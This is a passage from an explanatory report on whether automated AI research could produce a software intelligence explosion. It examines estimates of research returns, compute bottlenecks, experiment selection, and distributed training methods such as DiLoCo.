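The results also depend on the assumption that twice the effort gives twice the progress. If researchers duplicate each other's work, twice the effort gives only 2^λ times the progress, with λ below 1, and each doubling takes 2^(λ × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. The threshold stays at r = 1, but both slowing and acceleration become milder. With λ = 0.5, the ratios in the table become 1.16 for r = 0.7 and 0.94 for r = 1.2. For r = 1.2, the infinite sequence of doublings then takes about 18 months instead of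 nine, which leaves more time to notice what is happening.

Ord points out that a model of this kind describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because the AI researchers become more numerous but no smarter. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also use part of their effort to become more intelligent. But the model may also overestimate progress, because it assumes that extra AI researchers can make up for a fixed supply of experimental compute, and they may be able to do so only in part.

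### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before any AI system automates research, because the definition applies to human work too. If research effort grows by a steady percentage each year, cumulative effort eventually grows at the same rate. The return to research, r, is then the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

The best-documented estimate that Eth and Davidson use comes from Epoch AI and concerns image recognition. The efficiency of image recognition algorithms doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and arrived at a central estimate of 1.4 for r, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4 between the 5th and 95th percentiles. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints), 1.6 for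 the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve satisfiability problems (a type of logical puzzle). For language models, which matter most here, Eth and Davidson cite only a preliminary internal analysis by Epoch, which suggested a value at least as high as the one for image recognition.

As a cross-check, Eth and Davidson look at algorithms of all kinds. The median rate of improvement on large problems was 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, which they tell readers to treat with particular caution.

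Eth and Davidson then adjust the figures by judgement. Training efficiency leaves out some gains that multiply with it, such as better fine-tuning and faster text generation, and these might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities, as opposed to old ones achieved with less computing power, might raise it by a similar factor. This gives a best guess of about 1 to 4. They reduce it to about 0.5 to 2 because computing power grew throughout the period that the data cover, and in the software-only case it would not.

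Under the formula above, each doubling takes twice as long as the last at the bottom of this range and about 0.7 times as long at the top. The estimate is therefore compatible with either a rapid slowdown or a rapid acceleration. Eth and Davidson consider acceleration "at least decently likely" but say that nobody can be confident either way. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) also reports estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that fall on both sides of one. It describes the available measures of research inputs and outputs as very imperfect.

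The value of r depends on how research inputs are measured. Suppose that efficiency doubles every 12 months while the number of researchers doubles every 18. Counting only researchers gives an r of 1.5, which means acceleration. But if computing power for experiments grew much faster than the workforce, so that total research effort doubled every nine months, the same progress would give an r of 0.75, which means a slowdown. Cunningham and colleagues recommend a measure of effort that averages the growth of human researchers, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI researchers, weighted by what a company spends on each. AI companies have not published the figures needed to calculate it.

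Growing hardware could also have inflated the historical estimates, because each new scale of computing power gave researchers problems that nobody had worked on, and so a new supply of easy improvements. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that this supply might run out sooner on a fixed set of chips. Researcher counts also miss any change in researchers' average quality. Some of these errors raise the estimates of r and others lower them, and their sizes are unknown.

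The published estimates also do not provide independent confirmation. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models the speed-up in more detail but draws heavily on the same underlying estimates as Eth and Davidson. A mistake in those estimates would affect both analyses.

### The time for one turn of the loop

At r = 1.2, the doublings eventually take days, then hours, then seconds. Ord objects that this depends on treating progress as continuous, so that every tiny gain immediately helps produce the next. In practice, a gain in AI research has to go around the loop before it can help, and Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*.

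Capability can grow to infinity by a definite date only if the loop completes infinitely many turns before then, because each turn multiplies capability by a finite number. If no turn ever takes less than a week, at most 52 fit into a year, and capability is still finite at the end of it, however large the gains were. The generation time therefore has to shrink towards zero fast enough that the total time stays finite. Turns that take 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a month, and so on, take two months in total. Turns that take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a month, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their total time grows without limit, so capability is still finite at every date.

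The size of the gain per turn matters much less than whether the turns keep getting shorter. Ord shows that if turns shorten fast enough, even a small, fixed gain per turn takes capability to infinity in a finite time, whereas no gain per turn is large enough to do so if turns have a minimum length. A shrinking *doubling time* is not enough. Suppose every turn takes three months and successive turns multiply capability by 2, 4 and 16. The average doubling time falls from 3 months to 1.5 and then to 0.75, but only four turns fit into a year, so capability remains finite.

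Eth and Davidson had considered a version of this problem, since training a leading model takes months. They argue that a developer can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, the developer could cut a run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain left to improve the model. Improvements to prompting, fine-tuning or the software around a model don't require a full training run. They conclude that training time would probably delay a software explosion rather than prevent it.

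Ord agrees that each turn of the loop can get much shorter but thinks it very unlikely that its length can approach zero. A turn takes decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology, months for a better method of pretraining (the long first phase of training), and seconds for a change to the software around a model. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so their gains would soon run out if nothing else improved.

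If each turn of the loop brings the same percentage gain and the turns reach a minimum length, growth settles into an exponential. Ord thinks it plausible that progress would start at the steady rate human researchers achieve, then accelerate as AI systems shorten the loop. It would continue at a much higher steady rate once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally level off near a ceiling. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds a similar limit using a model in which a gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each development cycle, however much research a developer does. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, a small advantage could grow by at most 50% every six months.

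Hardly anyone expects capability to become literally infinite, so Ord's argument matters mainly for what people should measure. It does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration, because the growth rate can rise for a long time without capability ever becoming infinite. If a measure of intelligence grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and kept following that pattern, it would stay finite at every date, even though the simplest economic models would suggest a curve that becomes infinite at a definite date.

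A measurement of r has the same limitation, since a value above one today does not show how far the acceleration will go. Near the threshold, a small error in r can change a forecast from slowing to acceleration, and the available measurements are rough. Ord suggests that AI developers could be required to report their generation times, which are much easier to observe than r.

### Growth spurts and ceilings

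So far we have assumed that AI systems can improve algorithmic efficiency as a whole. If AI is far better at improving some components of efficiency than others, the result can be one of the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

A training process might use 100 units of computing power, split equally between two necessary components, only one of which AI systems can improve. When they double that component's efficiency, it needs 25 units instead of 50, and the total falls to 75. A second doubling brings the total to 62.5, and a third to about 56. Even if the AI systems make these improvements faster and faster, the total stays above 50, so the whole process never becomes twice as efficient. The elasticity of overall efficiency with respect to the improved component's efficiency equals that component's share of the total computing power, which falls from a half to a third,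 a fifth and a ninth. As this share falls, the feedback weakens until the condition for acceleration no longer holds.

A spurt also ends if the improved component can't be improved any further. A developer that measured r during the spurt could get a value well above one and wrongly expect it to last.

AI will probably first improve the components whose results are quick and easy to check. Anyone can time a faster way of running a model within minutes, but judging a new architecture, the basic design of a model, takes much more time and computing power. If this pattern holds, early gains from AI research will make AI seem more useful to the whole process than it is. The spurt resumes only if AI systems become good at improving the component that holds the others back.

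Capability may not keep accelerating even if efficiency as a whole does. The condition depends on how strongly capability responds to efficiency, and Cunningham and colleagues note that this response could weaken for broad capabilities but not for narrow ones. A shortage of suitable training data would have this effect. Ord makes the related point that much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and performance may level off on other tasks. In that case, even unlimited effective compute would not produce a system that surpassed people at everything.

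Cunningham and colleagues don't think the effect of efficiency on capability has weakened so far. They observe that capability, measured on Epoch's index, has risen by roughly the same number of points for each tenfold increase in training compute, across a very wide range. If efficiency acts on capability in the same way as compute does, its effect has probably been steady too. But this evidence comes from general benchmarks, which may contain few of the tasks where a shortage of data would show.

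According to Ord, the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, or flaws in the first self-improving system, might each stop an explosion well below the limits of intelligence itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* models what happens as AI nears such a limit. In its main example, research productivity falls with the square of the distance left to the frontier of the current approach. If the feedback stays equally strong, a reproduction number that starts at 2 drops to 1 when half the distance is gone. Gains that had been growing from cycle to cycle then begin to shrink, although much is left to discover. A major scientific advance could move the frontier further away and push the number above 1 again.

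## Does a fixed supply of compute stop the loop?

The fixed supply of chips may be a weak point in Eth and Davidson's software-only case. Automated researchers would have to run experiments to test their ideas, and millions of them could spend most of their time waiting for chips.

Researchers with a fixed supply of compute could still gain something by planning experiments better and wasting less computing power. But once they had removed the waste, the number of experiments they could run would limit the pace of research. Good ideas also get harder to find, so each advance would need more experiments than the last, and progress would slow. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this the best objection to a software explosion, but argues against it.

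### How well labour can replace compute

Economists use the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. For example, if every oven in a bakery needs exactly one baker, adding bakers without adding ovens produces no more bread. The higher σ is, the more bread the extra bakers can make with the same ovens.

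A standard formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function, assumes that σ stays the same whatever the mix of inputs:

research effort = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

K is experimental compute, L is research labour (human or AI), and a is the weight on compute. If K and L both start at one, research effort starts at one too. Suppose the two inputs have equal weights, labour grows 1,000-fold and compute stays fixed.

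- If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1. The labour term is 1,000^(−1), or 0.001, and the compute term is 1. Their average is 0.5005, and raising it to the power −1 gives about 2.
- If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5. The labour term is the square root of 1,000, or about 31.6, and the compute term is again 1. Their average is about 16.3, and squaring it gives about 266.

The same increase in labour therefore doubles research effort in one case and multiplies it by 266 in the other. Other values of σ give these results:

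| σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

Economists call the inputs *complements* if σ is below one and *substitutes* if it is above one. With complements, adding labour can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. But a company that increased its labour tenfold would have trouble telling whether it faced a ceiling. Its research effort would rise 2.8-fold at σ = 0.83, where there is a ceiling, and 3.2-fold at σ = 1, where there is none.

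The economists Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that if σ is above one, a return to research above one is still enough for self-sustaining acceleration when compute is fixed. If σ is below one, research effort stops growing once it reaches the ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if each advance makes the next one easier to find. If each advance did that, human researchers could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

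Even with a ceiling, progress could be rapid for a while. If σ is 0.83 and progress rises in proportion to research effort, research near the ceiling would produce ten years of advances at today's rate in less than four months. At σ = 0.7, which economists have estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing, the same advances would take about two years. In a passage that Forethought quotes, Epoch AI argued that at this value a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

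### Evidence from company spending

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research itself, using 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on prices, because a company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will buy more of whichever input gets cheaper, and σ determines how much more. If the price of computing power halves relative to wages, compute per employee doubles at σ = 1, quadruples at σ = 2, and rises by about 40% at σ = 0.5.

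When Whitfill and Wu measured compute in arithmetic operations, they found a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. They then measured it by how many experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models. If a company's research compute and the size of its largest training runs both grow tenfold, it can run no more of these experiments than before. With this measure, σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make extra labour useless without more experiments.

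The answers differ because an arithmetic operation became much cheaper relative to wages, while larger models made a near-frontier experiment more expensive. Over the same period, companies devoted a larger share of their spending to compute. If compute is priced by the operation, it was getting cheaper, and companies were choosing to use it in place of labour. If it is priced by the experiment, it was getting more expensive, and companies spent a larger share on it anyway because they could not do without it.

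Neither version is clearly right. The first has better data, but adding the size of training runs to the analysis changed the estimate, which should not have happened if that version described research correctly. The second depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, which Whitfill and Wu could not observe. Based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, which amounts to assuming that the number of such experiments never changed. A constant ratio other than a third would not affect the estimate of σ, but if the ratio rose or fell over the decade, the estimate could be badly wrong.

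Whitfill and Wu also repeated the analysis with fewer years, with DeepMind alone, and with other ways of measuring costs. They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, which is a little generous. Calculating the price of compute differently lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of one, though the difference from one could be chance. Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive. They cite the quality of the data and say it is also unclear whether the need for experimental compute rises as training runs get larger. The two versions of the analysis give opposite answers because they make opposite assumptions about this need.

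### How much compute goes to experiments

AI companies behave as if experiments matter. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went to the final training runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. The total comes from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown investors, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. Epoch estimated the cost of the final runs from the likely number of chips, the length of training and rental prices.

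Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that published their spending when they went public.

| Company | Spending on research and development compute | Share for final training runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

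The remainder paid for synthetic training data and models that the companies never released, as well as for testing ideas. The figures also measure spending rather than computation. Chips often sit idle between experiments or while someone fixes a failed job, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

A large share for experiments is consistent with either a low or a high σ. A company may spend heavily on compute because nothing can replace it (low σ), or because it is cheaper than hiring more people (high σ). But if a company spends efficiently, each input's share of spending equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill guess that compute accounts for 59 to 75% of research spending and use two thirds as their central value. Labour's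 share is then one third, so 1% more labour adds about a third of 1% to research effort.

A fixed supply of compute weakens the loop even if it doesn't put a ceiling on research effort. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is exactly one, a thousandfold increase in labour raises research effort only tenfold, and the return to research has to exceed three, rather than one, for progress to accelerate. When Ho and Whitfill adjust their estimates of the return for this, all of them are below one. One estimate, based on OpenAI's growth after the release of ChatGPT, drops from just under one to about a third.

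### Disputing the borrowed estimates

Sceptics borrow values of σ from other industries, ranging from about 0.45 to 0.87, which imply that AI research could never go more than 2 to 100 times as fast as today. Forethought replies that in the studies behind these values, the ratio of labour to capital typically varied only about twofold, and the workers did not become smarter or think faster. It also cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster research would go if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, rather than average. Their median guess was six times.

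Estimates of σ over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise around a more plentiful input. A factory might take years to reorganise, but Forethought suggests fast AI researchers could do it in days or weeks. They might also find ways to improve AI with few large experiments, such as refining the software around a model.

Forethought considers a maximum speed-up below tenfold implausible and one below thirtyfold somewhat implausible, so it puts σ between 0.83 and 1. In that range, the compute bottleneck would hardly matter until AI labour had grown by several orders of magnitude. The estimate of σ rests on a judgement about the maximum speed-up, so it should carry little weight with anyone who expects a low maximum, a position Forethought concedes a sceptic could take. Forethought gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could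 grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds a software explosion in 49% of simulations, but its model deliberately excludes shortages of experimental and training compute. The result is best read as the odds of an explosion if experiments don't limit progress.

### Choosing better experiments

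A researcher who picks experiments well learns more from the same chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 AI models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. At least two experts attempted each problem. Models and experts decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same AI coding agent ran everyone's experiments, using a single Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours.

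Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much chip time each participant needed to reach the same score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a compute multiplier of 2.3 relative to the best human attempt on each problem, which means it could match a given result in less than half the chip time. The 95% range for the multiplier is 1.15 to 4.37.

In the CES formula, this has the same effect as 2.3 times the experimental compute. With σ at 0.5 and 1,000 times the labour, research effort would rise to about 4.6 instead of 2. The ceiling would be higher but would remain, so research would keep accelerating only if the choice of experiments kept improving. Since December 2025 the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, which would be a sixteenfold increase per year if it continued. The quality of their final results, regardless of the chip time used, has doubled only about every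 15 months.

AI models are also getting better at predicting the results of experiments, which could let them skip those with a predictable outcome. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from guessing that each score would equal the previous one and the lowest error possible given random variation.

These problems were easier to experiment on than much of the work at a leading AI company, because each needed only a single chip and had a clear score that took minutes to calculate. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. They also classified 540 of the models' submissions and found no newly invented components, but the human experts did not invent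 any either. TasteVal is good evidence that AI can save compute when it applies and adapts known methods, but weaker evidence about the search for new ones.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also suggests that poor choices can matter more than scarce chips. The study gave OpenAI's Codex agent eight research problems and replaced its A6000 chips with more powerful H100s. The average score from an automated reviewer slipped from 4.51 to 4.26, which the paper attributes to the agent's experiment design. But an agent that designs poor experiments gains little from faster chips, so a more skilled agent might still run short of compute.

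### Smaller and cheaper experiments

Researchers can also save compute by testing ideas on small models. If an experiment with a thousandth of the compute of a frontier training run reliably predicts the result at full scale, a company can run 1,000 experiments with the compute of one frontier run. Companies already test ideas this way, however, and Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed ability to extrapolate does not change the condition for an explosion. To change it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from ever smaller tests. Small tests can also mislead, because the benefit of some algorithms depends on scale, and a company can confirm a prediction about a very large run only by doing one.

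Better algorithms could reduce the compute each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. If running models also becomes twice as efficient, the chips can support twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs have then doubled, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and the threshold for the return to research goes back to one.

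This reply works only if experiments at a given level of capability stay useful. If researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, better algorithms do not let them run more experiments, because the company uses the efficiency gain to train a more capable model with the same amount of compute. An experiment that needed 1% of the company's chips before the gain still needs 1% afterwards. Efficiency may also improve faster for running AI researchers than for running experiments, and with σ below one, the slower improvement would eventually limit the rate of progress.

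Forethought answers that the history of AI contradicts the claim that progress needs near-frontier experiments. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer experiments near that scale. If these experiments had been essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought says it did not. But the number of experiments each company can run may matter more than the worldwide total. A company that increases its spending on research and training at the same rate can run as many experiments at a thousandth of frontier scale as before, even while the worldwide total falls. The history is therefore compatible with a need for such experiments, at least within the leading companies.

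### Testing the bottleneck directly

Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments would now add more than further theory or statistics. They propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how many software improvements each group finds. If groups with little compute did nearly as well as the rest, the bottleneck would be weak. They also propose testing new algorithms at increasing scales to see how often gains in small runs carry over to large ones. A third set of experiments would separate the effect of better training data from the effect of better algorithms, since they would consider an explosion less likely if most progress came from data.

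Only a few companies could run the scaling tests in full, because testing an algorithm at frontier scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed a randomised experiment on labour and compute among the data they wanted from AI companies, and noted that it would be expensive. They suggested using AI labour instead of human labour to reduce the cost. A cheaper option would be for companies to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

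It would be hard to measure σ with the manager survey. With equal weights, doubling the number of researchers alone would raise research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2, and few managers could estimate their own progress precisely enough to tell these apart. Varying AI labour is more promising, because an experimenter can increase it a hundredfold or a thousandfold, and at that scale the two values of σ give very different results.

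Part of TasteVal comes close to such an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn kept experimental compute fixed and made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, which amounts to adding AI labour. The model's compute multiplier rose to 1.38 times its value at the usual maximum setting, while the total cost rose by 53%. The 95% range for that 1.38 figure runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so it includes no improvement. Across four levels of thinking, more thought generally went with a higher multiplier, so labour replaced some compute. The range of labour tested was too narrow to show whether adding more would eventually stop helping. Thinking also uses chips, which a company with a fixed supply would have to divert from other work.

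Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Companies with less compute can make up part of the difference through efficiency, as DeepSeek did when it came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. But followers can use ideas that a company with more compute has already tested. They can also train on its models' answers, and Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. Their success in catching up is therefore weak evidence that a company could make new discoveries with little compute.

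A slowdown in the supply of chips would be more informative, because it would affect the leaders too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress as a result of experimental compute. In their model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of AI time horizons. If the model includes human researchers, and their number keeps growing as before, the fall is about 45% instead of 50%. If compute growth did halve and the growth of time horizons fell by much less, experiments would be less of a constraint than the model assumes.

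## Can AI development be spread across many data centres?

When chips are scarce, a developer will want to use all the chips it controls, at every site. Whether it can use them together depends on how much data the sites have to exchange.

| Work | What the sites exchange | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running copies of a model | Text and code, plus the weights of each new version | Occasionally |
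| Separate experiments | Code and data, then results | At the start and end |
| Generating practice data for reinforcement learning | Finished attempts in one direction, updated weights in the other | Every few updates |
| Training one large model | A correction for every weight | At every training step |

Most of the research in the loop needs little communication between data centres. In the earlier illustration, 580,000 copies of a model each wrote ten tokens a second. At about four bytes per token, together they would produce roughly 190 megabits of text a second, or 0.2% of what a 100-gigabit link can carry. One copy of a large model usually has to stay in one place because it runs on several chips that exchange data constantly, but separate copies can work on different continents.

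An experiment that fits in one data centre is just as easy to place. If progress depends on experiments nearly as large as the largest training runs, some may need several sites and would then face the same difficulties as training across sites.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better kinds of answer more likely. Generating the attempts takes more chip time than learning from them, and any site with a recent copy of the weights can do it. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is only about 40 kilobytes. The updated weights are far larger, but Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains that the attempts can come from a version of the model two to five updates old, so the sites can keep working while the new weights arrive.

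### Why one training run is hard to divide

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, the model processes a batch of text, and the software calculates a correction to each weight to improve the model's predictions. Together, these corrections are called the *gradient*. Under *data parallelism*, a common way to divide the work, each site holds a complete copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The sites then average their gradients and apply the same update, which keeps their copies identical. In the simplest version, no site can start the next step until the average is ready.

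Suppose two sites connected by a 100-gigabit-per-second link train a model with one trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the gradient is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and takes 160 seconds to cross the link. Suppose also that each step takes 20 seconds of computing and that the chips wait during every exchange.

| | Exchange at every step | Exchange every 500 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
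| Computing between exchanges | 20 seconds | 10,000 seconds |
| Length of each exchange | 160 seconds | 160 seconds |
| Share of time spent computing | 11% | 98% |
| Time for 100,000 steps | 208 days | 23.5 days |

With an exchange at every step, adding the second site would slow training, because one site could process the whole batch alone in 40 seconds, while the pair needs 180. Exchanging every 500 steps removes almost all the waiting, but the two copies drift apart between exchanges because they learn from different text, so the developer needs a good way to recombine them. The developer could instead keep exchanging at every step and build a much faster link.

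### Building a faster network

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works out what the ordinary method would need in an extreme case. A hypothetical 10-gigawatt cluster, spread across 23 sites along 4,800 km of optical fibre in the eastern United States, trains a model with 72 trillion parameters. A signal crosses the whole network in 24 milliseconds, so distance alone adds little delay.

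The amount of data is a bigger problem. Each pair of neighbouring sites would need a connection of 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, an undersea cable across the Atlantic. At that speed, each exchange of data would take about 220 milliseconds, compared with nearly five seconds of computing per training step, so training would take at most 5% longer. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

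This result depends on very large batches. Epoch AI assumes 1.1 billion tokens per step, a figure it extrapolates from published experiments. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was trained with at most 63 million. With batches of 63 million tokens, each step would take about 0.27 seconds to compute, and exchanges between data centres could add some 80% to the training time. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data limits training in general beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, unless developers can make batches much larger. The hypothetical 10-gigawatt run would use 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

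### Exchanging less often

Researchers at Google DeepMind took the other route. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo* (short for "distributed low-communication"), describe a method that works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site takes many ordinary training steps, 500 in the main experiment, without contacting the others.
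3. Each site calculates how far every weight has moved since the start of the round, and the sites average these changes.
4. An "outer" update applies the average change to the copy from the start of the round. This update has momentum, so a weight that moved in the same direction in earlier rounds moves further.
5. Every site receives the updated copy, and the next round begins.

For example, suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and reaches 1.10 at one site and 1.06 at another. The average change is 0.08, so plain averaging would set the weight to 1.08. If the weight also rose in earlier rounds, momentum in the outer update might raise it to 1.10 instead. This difference matters because Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging performed poorly.

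In the main DiLoCo experiment, eight groups of chips trained a model with 150 million parameters. It reached a perplexity of 15.02, where perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token and lower is better. Ordinary data parallelism, with one large batch per step, reached 15.30 using the same amount of computing and 500 times as much communication. Using the same computing for eight times as many updates in sequence gave a better result than DiLoCo, 14.72, but training took eight times as long.

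Even with 1,000 steps between exchanges, perplexity was only 2.9% higher than with 50. However, the largest model in these experiments had 400 million parameters, and the one in the worked example is 2,500 times larger.

DiLoCo reduces the total amount of data sent between sites but still sends each update all at once. In the worked example, the link would be idle for nearly three hours, and then the chips would be idle for 160 seconds. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes to avoid this. The sites exchange one fragment of the model at a time, continue training while the fragment is in transit, and compress the change in each parameter to four bits.

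Using four bits per parameter instead of 16 would reduce an exchange for the trillion-parameter model from 2 terabytes to 500 gigabytes. If the developer divided the model into 25 fragments, the sites would send 20 gigabytes every 20 steps. Each transfer would take 1.6 seconds on the 100-gigabit link, less than a tenth of the time for a single step, and the chips would not have to wait for it.

In the largest test of the complete method, Douillard and colleagues trained a model with one billion parameters on 250 billion tokens. The two copies of the model exchanged 11 terabytes, compared with 4,418 terabytes for data parallelism. Both methods ended with the same loss, a measure of prediction error. The streaming version scored slightly higher on two benchmarks and about two points lower on a third. The researchers calculated that training over a link of one gigabit a second would take less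 than nine hours, compared with 1,097 hours for data parallelism.

Their simulations also suggest that larger models need hardly any more bandwidth than smaller ones. For models from one billion to 100 billion parameters, a link of 1 to 5 gigabits a second was enough to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, compared with 100 to 300 gigabits a second for data parallelism. A larger model has more data to send, but each step also takes longer to compute, which leaves more time to send it.

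### The cost in quality

These experiments left open how DiLoCo would perform with larger models and more sites. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, trained models of nine sizes with one to eight replicas, exchanging every 30 steps. Some of their results show how the loss differed from that of data parallelism with the same amount of training data:

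| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | No result |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | No result |

The penalty shrank as the models grew, and with two replicas it became a small advantage. With four replicas, though, it was no smaller at 10 billion parameters than at 2.4 billion. This may be because Charles and colleagues predicted the settings for the two largest models from those of the smaller ones instead of tuning them separately. But the penalty may also have stopped shrinking, and a forecast for a model a hundred times larger should allow for both possibilities.

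Lowering loss by 1% takes much more than 1% more computing, because loss falls slowly as models grow. By the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, lowering the loss by 1.1% takes a model about 12% larger and 12% more data, which together require about a quarter more computing. Epoch AI estimates from the study's results that going from one replica to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. On that estimate, eight equal sites would achieve about as much as five could without the penalty.

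Training becomes less efficient as it is spread across more sites. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that a run with 10,000 participants would need six times as much computing as a single centralised run. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) still describes the loss of quality with more replicas or longer rounds as an obstacle to using DiLoCo at a larger scale. A company spreading its training across a few large sites would therefore lose much less efficiency than a network of thousands of volunteers.

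### Continuing through failures

In the streaming version, the sites still have to go through the training steps together, so a failure at one site can delay the others. Failures are routine in a very large run. If each chip failed once a year on average, a run with 1.2 million chips would have a failure about every 26 seconds.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a way to train a model across separate groups of chips. Each group trains at its own speed and sends fragments of its model to a central program, which runs on ordinary processors. The program can update a fragment once it has received versions from a minimum number of groups, which can be one, but it waits briefly for more if there is time. It gives more weight to groups that have processed more data. When a failed group recovers, it fetches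 the current model weights and rejoins.

In a simulation of failures across 1.2 million chips in eight groups, the cluster did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for an ordinary system that can drop broken machines and 27% for one that cannot. Real models trained under the simulated failures scored about as well on benchmarks as models trained in the ordinary way. The largest models compared had 9 billion parameters, so the 1.2 million chips refer to the simulated failures, not the size of the training runs.

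The group has also tested the method over real distances. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The links between them carried 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing connections between data centres can roughly provide. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronisation. This is good evidence that the method works outside a simulation, but the model was far smaller than frontier models.

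Another variant, *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), keeps the sites' copies of the model close to each other rather than identical. In its experiments, chips spent much less time waiting, and quality was comparable to or nearly the same as DiLoCo's.

### Training inside large companies

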